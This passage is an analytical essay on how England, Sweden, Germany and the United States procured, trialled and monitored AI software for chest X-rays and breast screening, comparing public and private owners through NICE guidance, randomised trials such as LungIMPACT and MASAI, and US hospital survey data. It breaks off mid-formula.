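A chest X-ray is often the first test for lung cancer. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer reports on it, and a suspicious shadow should lead to a CT scan. AI software can mark possible abnormalities on the image, as a second reader would, and move suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. The British government set money aside for this software in mid-2023, while NICE was still assessing whether it worked.

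### The money came before the verdict

In June 2023 the Department of Health and Social Care announced a £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund. NHS England shared the money among 12 imaging networks, regional groups of trusts that work together on scans. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, so the fund was worth about £318,000 for each trust covered. Officials wanted shorter waits, smaller backlogs and less pressure on staff.

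In September, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) recommended none of 14 products for routine use. NICE found no evidence on ten of them. The studies of the other four all used old X-rays, and most did not make clear where the patients had come from. GPs usually order chest X-rays to rule cancer out, whereas hospital patients are more likely to be seriously ill, with disease that is easier to see, so software that does well on hospital patients may do worse on a GP's. NICE warned that the software could lead staff to miss cancers or order unnecessary CT scans.

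In its draft, NICE proposed allowing the software only in research. The final version also allowed use paid for by companies or from non-core NHS funds. Hospitals that already had the software could keep using it if they evaluated it and a clinician reviewed every X-ray. But NICE still advised the NHS not to use it for clinical decisions until there was more evidence, and that advice stands.

The government committed money for 66 trusts before NICE, its assessor, had reported. This did not directly contradict NICE's guidance. The fund was ring-fenced, so it probably counts as non-core money, and NICE lists it among the projects that should supply the missing evidence. The guidance also covers only X-rays requested by GPs, while some of the networks used the software on inpatients and emergency patients as well. But a research programme could have been much smaller, since the randomised trial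 that answered one of NICE's main questions needed five trusts.

### Sixty-six bids for two winners

For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed 10 of the 12 networks between March and September 2024. They interviewed 51 staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. One of the two missing networks had joined late and the other was having serious trouble implementing the software, so the study may make the process look smoother than it was.

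It still ran far behind schedule. The researchers studied three networks closely:

| | Contract signed | Software in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September–December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July–December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

Of the programme's 66 trusts, 24 were using the software by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

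Suppliers first had to get onto a national list, which required checks on areas such as device approval, data protection and cyber security. Each network then assembled a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and others to score the bids. The ten networks received an average of 6.6 bids each. Sixteen companies bid, and two won all the contracts. One appears to be Harrison.ai, which states in *From Pilot to National Infrastructure* that it supplies six of the fund's networks.

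Most of the winning products scored highest for quality, which is reassuring only if the panels could judge quality. Some members told the researchers that they weren't confident in their knowledge of AI or their ability to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of technical paperwork and did little to adapt their plans to the hospitals' computer systems. Some networks coped by asking each member to score only the criteria that matched their expertise. Every panel had to consider equality, but interviewees said it rarely changed the choice, and some saw it as box-ticking.

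EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* covers a comparison of chest X-ray products in which the share of tumours found ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Three products found more tumours than the radiologists' reports had, and four found fewer. Specificity, the share of cancer-free X-rays that the software correctly leaves alone, ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%. If a hospital X-rayed 10,000 patients and 60 had lung cancer, software within those ranges would find between about 12 and 47 of the cancers and raise false alarms on between about 160 and 4,100 of the other patients. A product that finds more cancers usually raises more false alarms too, so a panel choosing a product has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to find more cancers, and bid documents are a poor basis for that decision.

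The NHS could have compared the sixteen companies' products once, on the same X-rays, and given every network the results. Instead, ten panels of busy clinicians scored bids separately, with templates and advice from the national team. Supporters of public ownership expect a public system to avoid this duplication. Some local choice made sense because hospitals' computer systems differ, but the software's accuracy on a standard set of X-rays would be the same for every panel.

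Losing bidders caused further delays. They contacted every network, and their responses ranged from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. Several network staff had never dealt with anything like it and thought the AI market might be more commercial than those they were used to.

### One owner, 66 organisations

The state owns all 66 trusts, but the networks had no authority to sign contracts for them. Some networks chose a lead trust to sign and had the others agree to adopt its contract. In other networks, each trust handled its own contracting.

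Installation had the same problem. Trusts use different systems for storing and listing scans, so engineers often had to connect the software separately in each one. One network had already standardised its systems and avoided this. Another chose to standardise during the programme, which delayed this tool but may help with later ones. Trusts also had their own safety and data-protection forms, and many would not accept anyone else's. Some approval committees met infrequently. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined a longer project meeting and went through the hazards there, which got the software approved sooner. Dedicated project managers helped a lot where networks had them. Elsewhere, clinical staff did the work on top of their normal jobs.

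Staff did useful checking during the slow approvals, which may otherwise look like the excessive caution that critics of public ownership complain about. They tested the software on old X-rays and ran it in the background on new ones before it went live. All the networks required staff to finish their own assessment before looking at the software's, and gave the human reading precedence.

Other precautions were weaker. At one site, access to the system was not individual, so the hospital had to work out during a safety review how to make sure that only trained staff used the tool. It settled on a training log, but staff recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people come and go. Senior clinicians in some networks asked who would be accountable if a condition were missed, and the training did not cover this. Four networks intended to inform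 patients through posters, leaflets or media, two had no plans, and one would tell only patients who asked.

To find out whether the software helped, NHS England released the money only to networks that supplied data from before it was installed. Seven networks struggled to provide the data quickly, often because staff had to link records from several systems by hand. Although the state owned these hospitals, it relied on a funding condition that a payer could also set for a private hospital.

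### A trial of the order of reading

While the networks were buying, five NHS trusts were already using chest X-ray software in a randomised trial, LungIMPACT, which ran from July 2023 to December 2024. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial used qXR, a Qure.ai product and one of the ten for which NICE had found no evidence. All the X-rays came from GP referrals, which account for about 2.2 million of the more than seven million chest X-rays that English hospitals take each year.

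In the LungIMPACT trial, the software analysed every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. On about half of weekdays, chosen at random, the software also sent an alert to the radiology worklist when it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report on that X-ray immediately. On the other days the queue ran as usual. The trial therefore tested the effect of changing the order in which staff read X-rays. It did not test whether the software helps them find more cancers, because they could see its marks on all days.

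Randomising days meant that the hospitals didn't have to ask each patient for consent. Notices explained the study and how to opt out, and one person did. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, more than half of them from Leicester. These are the median times from the X-ray:

| Median time from X-ray to | Queue ordered by AI | Usual queue |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan (all scans) | 53 days | 53 days |
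| CT scan (scans within 14 days only) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis was also similar in the two groups. The time to a CT scan (53 days) was longer than the time to a diagnosis (44 days) because many of the scans were unrelated to the original X-ray. The researchers therefore also looked at scans within 14 days.

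The AI-ordered queue saved 13 hours at the start of a process that takes about six weeks. NHS standards require a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Only 477 scans in the trial met that limit, 241 with the AI-ordered queue and 236 without. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran it: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". He meant telling the patient, booking the scan, finding a clinic slot and getting the specialists together.

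An earlier trial by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. Radiographers reported on X-rays immediately, without AI prioritisation, and sent suspicious cases directly for a same-day CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial was small, with 49 cancers, but unlike LungIMPACT, it changed what happened after the report.

Woznitza and colleagues call their result conclusive, and recommend that hospitals using chest X-ray software for patients like these leave out AI prioritisation. They planned for 265 cancers in each group, enough to detect a cut of ten days, and got 269 and 289. A smaller benefit is still possible, because the confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. Saving a week would be worthwhile if it cost little, but nobody has shown that prioritisation does so.

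LungIMPACT also suggests that patients lost very little when their NHS trusts waited until 2025 for the queue-ordering function. Those patients may have lost something by going without a second reader, but the trial can't show how much.

### What the software marked and the reports did not

The trial does contain some information about detection. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people. The researchers sorted them by whether the software and the written report had called the original X-ray normal or abnormal:

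| Software | Report | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The software flagged 503 of the 558 and the reports 472. The comparison is not fair, because the people writing the reports could see the software's marks, and because "abnormal" here includes findings unrelated to cancer, such as an enlarged heart. Software that flags more X-rays will flag more of the ones that turn out to matter. But the 53 patients in the second row waited a median of more than three months for a diagnosis after the software flagged their X-ray and a person reported it as normal. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few of these cases in which the reporter had definitely made a mistake, and plan to study the cases further.

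False alarms help explain how a reader could dismiss an important mark. The software's findings differed from the report in some way on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. Experienced radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these and rejected 5,783 of the 7,089 nodules (small rounded spots) that the software had marked. The people who wrote the reports said most false alarms were quick to dismiss, but the researchers worry that staff who dismiss them all day may stop trusting the software.

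According to the paper's summary, reviewers found 6,750 X-rays that needed action. That number seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The recommendations listed in the paper add up to 4,994, or about 19% of the X-rays reviewed. Reviewers advised a CT scan for suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, and doctors later diagnosed 232 cancers in that group.

These reviews are the closest thing the NHS has to a safety record for chest X-ray software, and hospitals usually skip this kind of monitoring. The reviews would be hard to keep up, because if software and reports disagreed at the same rate on all 2.2 million GP referrals, staff would have to recheck more than 600,000 X-rays a year. Outside a trial, a hospital could instead review a random sample, plus every case in which the software suspected cancer and the report did not.

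Nobody seems to have published a count of safety incidents from the fund's hospitals, though some may have occurred. Ramsay's team finished its first round of interviews before most trusts had switched the software on. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the plan for the second round, covers patient outcomes, diagnostic accuracy, safety and cost, with three trusts studied in depth and up to nine more in less detail. The team expected to report by the end of February 2026. In March the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank whose researchers worked on the evaluation, concluded in its *Infographic* (2026) that AI showed promise for wider use, but that the NHS needed better resourcing and a better understanding of what the tools did for patients.

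### Every trust by 2029

Three months after LungIMPACT appeared, the government promised £20 million to put AI chest X-ray tools into every NHS trust in England by 2029. Its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology "proven" but does not mention the trial or NICE's guidance.

The money is for tools that act as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists by marking the image. The government mentioned prioritising urgent cases only when describing a separate £8.1 million for research on six other technologies. It did not say whether the new hospitals would also get the queue-ordering function, which some of the fund's networks already use.

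The government's reasons for the spending contradict LungIMPACT, but the spending itself doesn't, because LungIMPACT never compared X-rays read with the software against X-rays read without it. The government expects faster diagnosis and treatment because radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". LungIMPACT found that faster reports sped up neither diagnosis nor treatment. The government's comparison is also strange, since it seems to set the current average for all scans against the earlier time for only the most complex ones, and the government described no group of similar hospitals without the software.

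Before-and-after figures can mislead even when they compare like with like. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced AI for chest X-rays. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so the evaluators could not attribute the improvement to the software. Costs rose by £3.59 per X-ray. At that rate, seven million X-rays a year would add £25 million in annual costs, more than the £20 million the government has promised for the whole extension. English trusts may well pay less, but the government has not said who will pay for the software once that money runs out.

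The rollout conflicts more sharply with NICE, which still advises that the evidence for GP referrals is insufficient and that the software shouldn't guide clinical decisions. A hospital could follow that advice by using the tool only inside an evaluation, but the government regards the software as settled and announced a rollout. It may turn out to be right about detection, since the 53 cancers suggest that there is something for a second reader to find, but it did not have the evidence when it made the promise.

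Shleifer's warning about politicians fits these events fairly well. A minister gains from announcing new technology for patients but gains little from waiting for an assessor. Private executives can also buy software too early, but a hospital chain can't commit every hospital in a country at once.

The trial behind this criticism also came from the public system. The five NHS trusts shared cancer standards and routine records, which let the researchers follow tens of thousands of patients without recruiting them individually, and an independent statistician did the analysis. Qure.ai would have had little reason to pay for a trial that might show one of its product's functions to be useless. Private hospitals could randomise days in the same way if someone paid them to, so the trial probably depended more on public research funding and shared records than on state ownership of the hospitals.

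The bottleneck may also ease. The Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) reports that the NHS had 125 more CT and MRI scanners in March 2026 than two years earlier, but does not give separate figures for each type. If patients can get a CT scan within a day or two of a suspicious X-ray, saving 13 hours on the report might start to matter, and LungIMPACT's result would need to be checked again.

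NICE will probably assess the software again. According to Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026), ministers have referred AI for GPs' chest X-rays to the programme through which the NHS will fund some technologies nationally, subject to further evidence. If NICE then finds that the software isn't worth its price, hospitals will already have been promised it.

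## Breast-screening AI as a public trial and as a paid extra

England promised chest X-ray software to every trust before any trial had compared reading X-rays with and without it. Swedish researchers made that comparison for breast screening, while a private American company charged its patients for similar software.

Breast screening gives healthy women a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to find cancer before it causes symptoms. Sweden invites most women every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each scan. American women usually go every year, and one radiologist reads each scan. AI can therefore take over part of the second reader's work in Europe, but in the United States it assists the only reader.

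### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial ran in Sweden's public screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 eligible women, 53,043 to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas.

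The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the first results, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44.2% fewer readings. This reduction means that most scans in the AI group had only one human reader, so the researchers also had to check whether more cancers were being missed.

The best check is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next one due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, or about 82 cancers against 93. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be chance. The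 researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a 20% rise, and they narrowly did.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and this difference was statistically significant. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

Extra detections raise this figure even when interval cancers don't fall. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the other group, 1.76 per 1,000, screening would still have caught 78% of cancers. So about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer cancers appearing later.

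This matters because screening also finds some cancers that would never have made the woman ill, a problem known as overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers found in MASAI were mostly a real gain, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), although that comparison was only descriptive. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not cause more false alarms.

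### When radiologists choose their scans

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large, but its radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Software from the German company Vara tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist dismissed a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

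The radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose which software to use. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because it could enlarge all four views of the breasts at once. The scans read without AI therefore already contained more cancers. The researchers learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

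The new method adjusted for which radiologists had read a scan and whether the software had tagged it as normal. It gave most weight to readers who often worked both with and without AI. The adjustment raised the detection rate with AI from 6.4 to 6.7 per 1,000 and lowered the rate without AI from 6.0 to 5.7, widening the gap from about 8% to 17.6%.

The adjustment more than doubles the effect, so the result depends on whether it correctly accounts for why radiologists chose as they did. Eisemann and colleagues tested it with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the method works, and found a difference of only 0.8%. That is reassuring, and MASAI's results also support the finding. But of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always spread. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2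 per 1,000, could be chance. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, and the study had no figures yet on interval cancers.

### Britain's trial, a year late

The British government announced EDITH, a trial of nearly 700,000 women, on 4 February 2025. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI products would be tested at 30 sites from that April. The public registry ISRCTN still listed the trial as "not yet recruiting" in April 2026, but had changed this to "recruiting" by July.

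The entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets out a plan for 660,000 women, with enrolment from May 2026 to November 2028. Each centre receives one AI product by lot. Chance also decides which of three methods the centre uses on a given clinic day:

- two human readers, as now;
- one human reader, with AI as the second;
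- AI first, which sends low-risk scans to one human reader and high-risk scans to two.

Women can opt out. The researchers will report results by ethnicity and income group and count interval cancers for three years. They also plan to run the competing products on the same set of mammograms, which nobody did for the ten NHS panels that chose chest X-ray software. They aim to work out how to monitor the software in a national rollout before one begins.

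### A $40 extra

In the United States, a company needed only FDA clearance to start selling breast-screening AI. RadNet, an investor-owned operator of imaging centres, owns the breast-screening AI developer DeepHealth. In February 2023, one of RadNet's divisions began to offer an "enhanced" mammogram for an extra fee. According to Applied Radiology's *Radiology Imaging Associates Launches AI-Powered Enhanced Breast Cancer Detection Program*, the fee covered a reading by the software, a further review of certain suspicious scans, an estimate of the woman's lifetime risk, and a telephone line for questions. The price was $40 by late 2024, according to Radiology Business' *Women who pay for mammography AI see higher cancer detection rates* (2024).

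*Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography*, by DeepHealth's researchers, covers the service's first year. Ten practices offered it to 747,604 women, and 23% paid. The share rose to 33% in the final month and had reached 36% when the researchers presented their results. Radiologists found 5.95 cancers per 1,000 women who paid and 4.15 per 1,000 who didn't, a difference of 43%. They called back 10.9% of paying women for more tests, compared with 8.8% of the others.

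The researchers attributed 21 points of the 43% difference to the programme and 22 to higher-risk women enrolling more often, according to RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from the radiologists' society that hosted the presentation. About half of the apparent benefit therefore came from which women chose to pay.

### Why paying women are a poor comparison

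A woman whose mother had breast cancer has more reason to spend $40 on a better reading. She is also more likely to have a cancer that any reader would find, with or without software. The ratio between the two detection rates therefore combines two effects:

(rate among payers ÷ rate among non-payers) = (effect of payers' different risk) × (effect of the programme).

The left side is about 1.43 (5.95 ÷ 4.15), but both terms on the right are unknown, and many pairs of numbers multiply to 1.43.

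| If payers would have had this many more cancers found anyway | then the programme itself raised detection by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 43% | 0% |

RadNet's estimate is close to the middle row. To choose a row, researchers have to estimate the payers' cancer risk from recorded facts such as age and breast density. But a woman may pay because she has noticed a change in her breast and told nobody, and no adjustment can allow for that. The bias could also run the other way. Women who never miss a yearly scan may be more willing to pay, and their scans should show fewer cancers because earlier ones have already been found and treated.

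If RadNet had randomly assigned all 747,604 women to the two groups, each would have had about half of those with a family history and about half of those who had noticed a change, whether or not anyone had recorded it. The first term on the right would be close to 1, and the gap between the groups would measure the programme's effect. Chance would still leave small differences, but they shrink as the trial grows, and the confidence interval shows how large they might be.

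EDITH will count women in the group they were randomly assigned to even when the software can't read their scans, which is often the case for women with breast implants. Dropping these women from the AI groups alone would make the groups different again.

A company can also avoid self-selection by giving the software to everyone. DeepHealth's ASSURE study did this at 109 American imaging sites in 2022, before the paid service began. In *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) compared 208,891 scans from August to December 2022 with 370,692 from the months before the software arrived. Cancer detection rose 21.6%, from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 scans, which is almost exactly the increase that the paid programme's researchers credited to AI.

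ASSURE is better evidence than the paid programme, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and women who come for screening in autumn may differ from those who come in spring. The service includes a second look by a breast specialist at the 8% of scans that the software flagged as suspicious and the first radiologist did not. Louis and colleagues could not separate the software's contribution to the gain from the specialist's. All of them were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth, and the company treats the data as its intellectual property, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

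### The American trial

PRISM is a randomised trial of AI in breast screening, covering about 400,000 mammograms at six American medical centres. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a research funder that Congress created in 2010, is paying for it. Soon after each scan is taken, a computer assigns it to be read with or without AI, so radiologists can't choose which scans are read with AI, as some did in Germany. The trial began in October 2025, and FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection* listed all six centres as recruiting in June 2026. AI Analytics' *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the registry entry, gives March 2028 for the main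 data and March 2030 for the end of the study. PRISM uses Transpara, so it won't show how well RadNet's service works.

Hannah Milch, one of PRISM's leaders, justifies the trial by pointing to computer-aided detection, an older technology that marked suspicious spots without modern AI. Based on promising experiments, the FDA cleared it and insurers paid for it. By 2016 more than 90% of American imaging centres were using it, although large studies had found that it increased recalls and made readings less accurate. The National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Intervention for Improving Interpretation of Screening Mammography* also links computer-aided detection to patient harm and excess costs.

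### Who had it first, and who went without

The public systems were sometimes faster. Swedish women in MASAI's AI group had AI-supported screening from April 2021, 13 months before the ASSURE sites started theirs. But only half the women in the trial got it, and the full results didn't appear until January 2026, when RadNet had already been selling its service for almost three years.

British women have waited longer for AI screening. At its planned pace, EDITH would screen about 14,000 women a month in its two AI groups. If AI finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, as in MASAI, the 13-month delay meant that roughly 180 women missed an earlier diagnosis, though some of these would have been overdiagnoses.

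In its first year, about 172,000 women paid for RadNet's programme and 576,000 did not. If RadNet's estimate of a 21% gain in detection is right, the software and the extra review would have found about 500 more cancers among the women who didn't pay. Louis and colleagues found that detection rose by similar proportions in Black, Hispanic and white women when every eligible scan went through the software. But neither the press release nor the abstract on the paid programme gives the race or income of the women who paid.

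In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could AI Deepen the Disparities with Breast Imaging Access?* (2026), radiologist Amy Patel worries that the lack of insurance payment for breast AI could make care less equal. Insurance payment would remove the $40 barrier, but also one of the few limits on adoption, and insurers paid for computer-aided detection too. Insurers could address both problems by paying for AI only at centres that join a trial, much as Medicare already does for some procedures.

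### What each system knows about harm

The four large studies measured different things:

| Study | Who decided which scans got AI | Cancers found per 1,000 (with AI, without) | Women recalled (with AI, without) | Interval cancers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Chance | 6.4, 5.0 | 2.2%, 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | Yes |
| PRAIM, Germany (adjusted) | Radiologists | 6.7, 5.7 | 3.7%, 3.8% | No |
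| ASSURE, US | The date of the scan | 5.6, 4.6 | 11.1%, 10.6% | No |
| Paid programme, US | Women | 5.95, 4.15 | 10.9%, 8.8% | No |

In ASSURE, radiologists recalled about six more women per 1,000 and found one more cancer, so each extra cancer came with about five extra false alarms. In the first 80,033 MASAI women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

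Missed cancers are much harder to count, and of these four studies only MASAI has counted them. Louis and colleagues reported no adverse events, but said they lacked the follow-up to report interval cancers or stage at diagnosis. A woman whose cancer was missed by both the software and the radiologist would appear healthy in their data, and might be diagnosed a year later at a hospital outside RadNet.

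EDITH and PRISM will find such women through cancer registries, which record cases wherever doctors diagnose them. A private chain could also ask to link its records to the registries.

### Private clinics in organised programmes

Sweden's screening programme is public, but organised screening doesn't require publicly owned clinics. German screening follows one binding national guideline, and PRAIM's researchers included radiologists from what appear to be private practices, such as the Radiological Institute Dr. von Essen in Koblenz. PRISM randomises scans at both public and private centres. Four of its six centres belong to state universities, and the other two, Boston Medical Center and the University of Miami, are private non-profits.

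The three randomised trials all had an outside funder: Swedish cancer charities and the government for MASAI, a British public research body for EDITH, and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute for PRISM. ASSURE had no outside funder. A company that charges $40 a scan has little reason to run such a trial itself, because it would have to turn away half the women willing to pay, though DeepHealth's researchers said they hoped for randomised trials.

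Public payers also have an interest in the result. A programme short of radiologists benefits from 44% fewer readings even if AI finds no extra cancers, so it may be more willing to accept a small risk of missing more cancers. MASAI's 20% margin reflected a judgement about acceptable risk, and a patient might have set it lower.

The same company may be the developer in both systems. In Scotland, NHS Grampian and the University of Aberdeen used money from an NHS award to evaluate software from Kheiron Medical Technologies. They reported 10.4% more cancers found, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). Kheiron now belongs to DeepHealth, a RadNet subsidiary that sells a reading for $40 in the United States.

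## Which owners test and monitor the AI they use

A randomised trial such as MASAI shows that a product worked where the researchers tried it. Other hospitals still have to check whether it works on their own patients and keeps working. The most direct evidence on which owners do this comes from the United States, where the federal health department pays for a yearly survey of hospital technology.

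The American Hospital Association sends its survey to hospital chief executives, and the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer, answers it. Some questions concern predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment. Respondents state what share of these models they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. They answer separately for accuracy, for bias (such as more frequent false alarms for patients of one race) and for monitoring after installation.

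Chang and colleagues broke down the 2024 answers by type of hospital owner. They count hospitals owned by states, counties and cities as government hospitals. The last three rows cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.

| 2024 survey | Government | Non-profit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 44% | 80% | 69% |
| Test it for accuracy | 53% | 72% | 83% |
| Test it for bias | 43% | 55% | 83% |
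| Monitor it after installation | 48% | 56% | 81% |

Government hospitals used predictive AI least and reported the least checking of every kind. For-profit hospitals reported the most checking, 30 to 40 percentage points more than government hospitals. Supporters of public ownership would expect the reverse, because they think private owners gain most from skipping checks.

Chang and colleagues don't state what share of its models a hospital had to check to count in the last three rows, but the overall totals indicate that it was all or most. Averaging each row across the groups, weighted by their number of AI users, gives 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring. These figures match the overall shares of hospitals using predictive AI that checked all or most of their models. The shares that checked at least a few are much higher, at 82%, 74% and 79%. A government hospital outside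 the 53% may therefore still test some of its models.

Between 15% and 21% of respondents, depending on the question, didn't know how many models their hospital had evaluated. It is unclear whether Chang and colleagues counted these hospitals as not testing. If they did, some of the gap may reflect how well informed the respondents were.

Unchecked AI can only harm patients in hospitals that use AI, so the rows need to be multiplied together. Out of every 100 hospitals of each type, the survey implies roughly these numbers:

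| Of every 100 hospitals | Government | Non-profit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictive AI | 56 | 20 | 31 |
| Use it and monitor all or most of it | 21 | 45 | 56 |
| Use it but don't monitor most of it | 23 | 35 | 13 |

Non-profit hospitals are the most likely to run mostly unmonitored predictive AI, because so many of them use it. Government hospitals are the most likely to have none, so if the tools are worth having, the delay in adopting them could harm their patients.

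### How much of the gap comes from ownership

Nobody checks the hospitals' survey answers, and a hospital that briefly looked at a month of alerts and one that ran a statistical study on a year's patients can both report that they evaluated a model for accuracy. Only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that responded least, based on size, owner, chain membership and location, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had nothing good to report.

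The gap between government and non-profit hospitals is also recent. In 2023 it was 5 points for accuracy testing and 3 for bias testing, small enough to be due to chance. In 2024 non-profits reported much more testing, while the government figure for accuracy testing fell from 55% to 53%. That year's 8-point gap in monitoring could still be due to chance.

Chang and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for other differences between hospitals, some of which matter more than ownership. Among hospitals that use AI, 41% of independent hospitals tested all or most models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in a larger system. The figures were 31% and 62% for bias testing, and 38% and 62% for monitoring. Accuracy testing was also more common at hospitals with the market-leading record system (80%) than at those with other systems (52%).

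Nong and colleagues' finding that richer hospitals and chain members test more came from the previous year's survey. In that survey, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill. Testing also depended on what the model was for, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals that predicted inpatients' risks were the most likely to test, and those that used models for billing or to follow up outpatients were less likely to. The researchers suggested that hospitals may consider these uses less risky. An owner that uses AI mainly for billing could therefore test less than one that uses it mainly on the wards, even if both are equally careful.

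Differences in AI use between owners can shrink or reverse after adjustment for other hospital characteristics. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, combined the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Before adjustment, 51% of government hospitals, 83% of non-profits and 70% of for-profits used predictive models. After adjustment for size, system membership, record vendor, location and similar factors, the non-profit lead over government hospitals shrank from 31 points to 4.4. For-profit hospitals went from 18 points ahead of government hospitals to 8.5 points behind. Huang and colleagues did not make the same adjustment for testing, so the testing gap might or might not shrink in the same way.

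Hospitals in a system are 35 points more likely than independent ones to test their AI for accuracy. By a rough calculation, for that difference alone to produce the 19-point gap between government and non-profit hospitals, independent hospitals would have to be 54 points more common among the government AI users than among the non-profit ones (19 ÷ 35 = 0.54). That would be a very large difference, but it is possible because government hospitals are a small group. System membership can't fully explain the for-profit figure of 83%, which is higher than the 76% for all system hospitals.

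### What the for-profit answers may be worth

The for-profit figures have a different weakness because they come from few hospitals, many of which belong to a few chains. Only 222 for-profit hospitals answered the question about use, and about 150 of them used predictive AI. If a chain's head office decides how to test models, or fills in the survey for all its hospitals, dozens of answers give no more information than one.

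Some details in the data suggest that whole hospital systems, rather than individual hospitals, make these decisions. In 2024 the for-profit figures for accuracy testing, bias testing and monitoring were almost identical, at 83%, 83% and 81%, while among government and non-profit hospitals they were further apart. The share of for-profit AI users with models they had developed themselves fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024, and hospitals acting separately are unlikely to have caused so large a drop in one year. Chang and colleagues attribute large changes in where hospitals get their models partly to decisions by whole systems.

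Statisticians can estimate how many independent answers such a group is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

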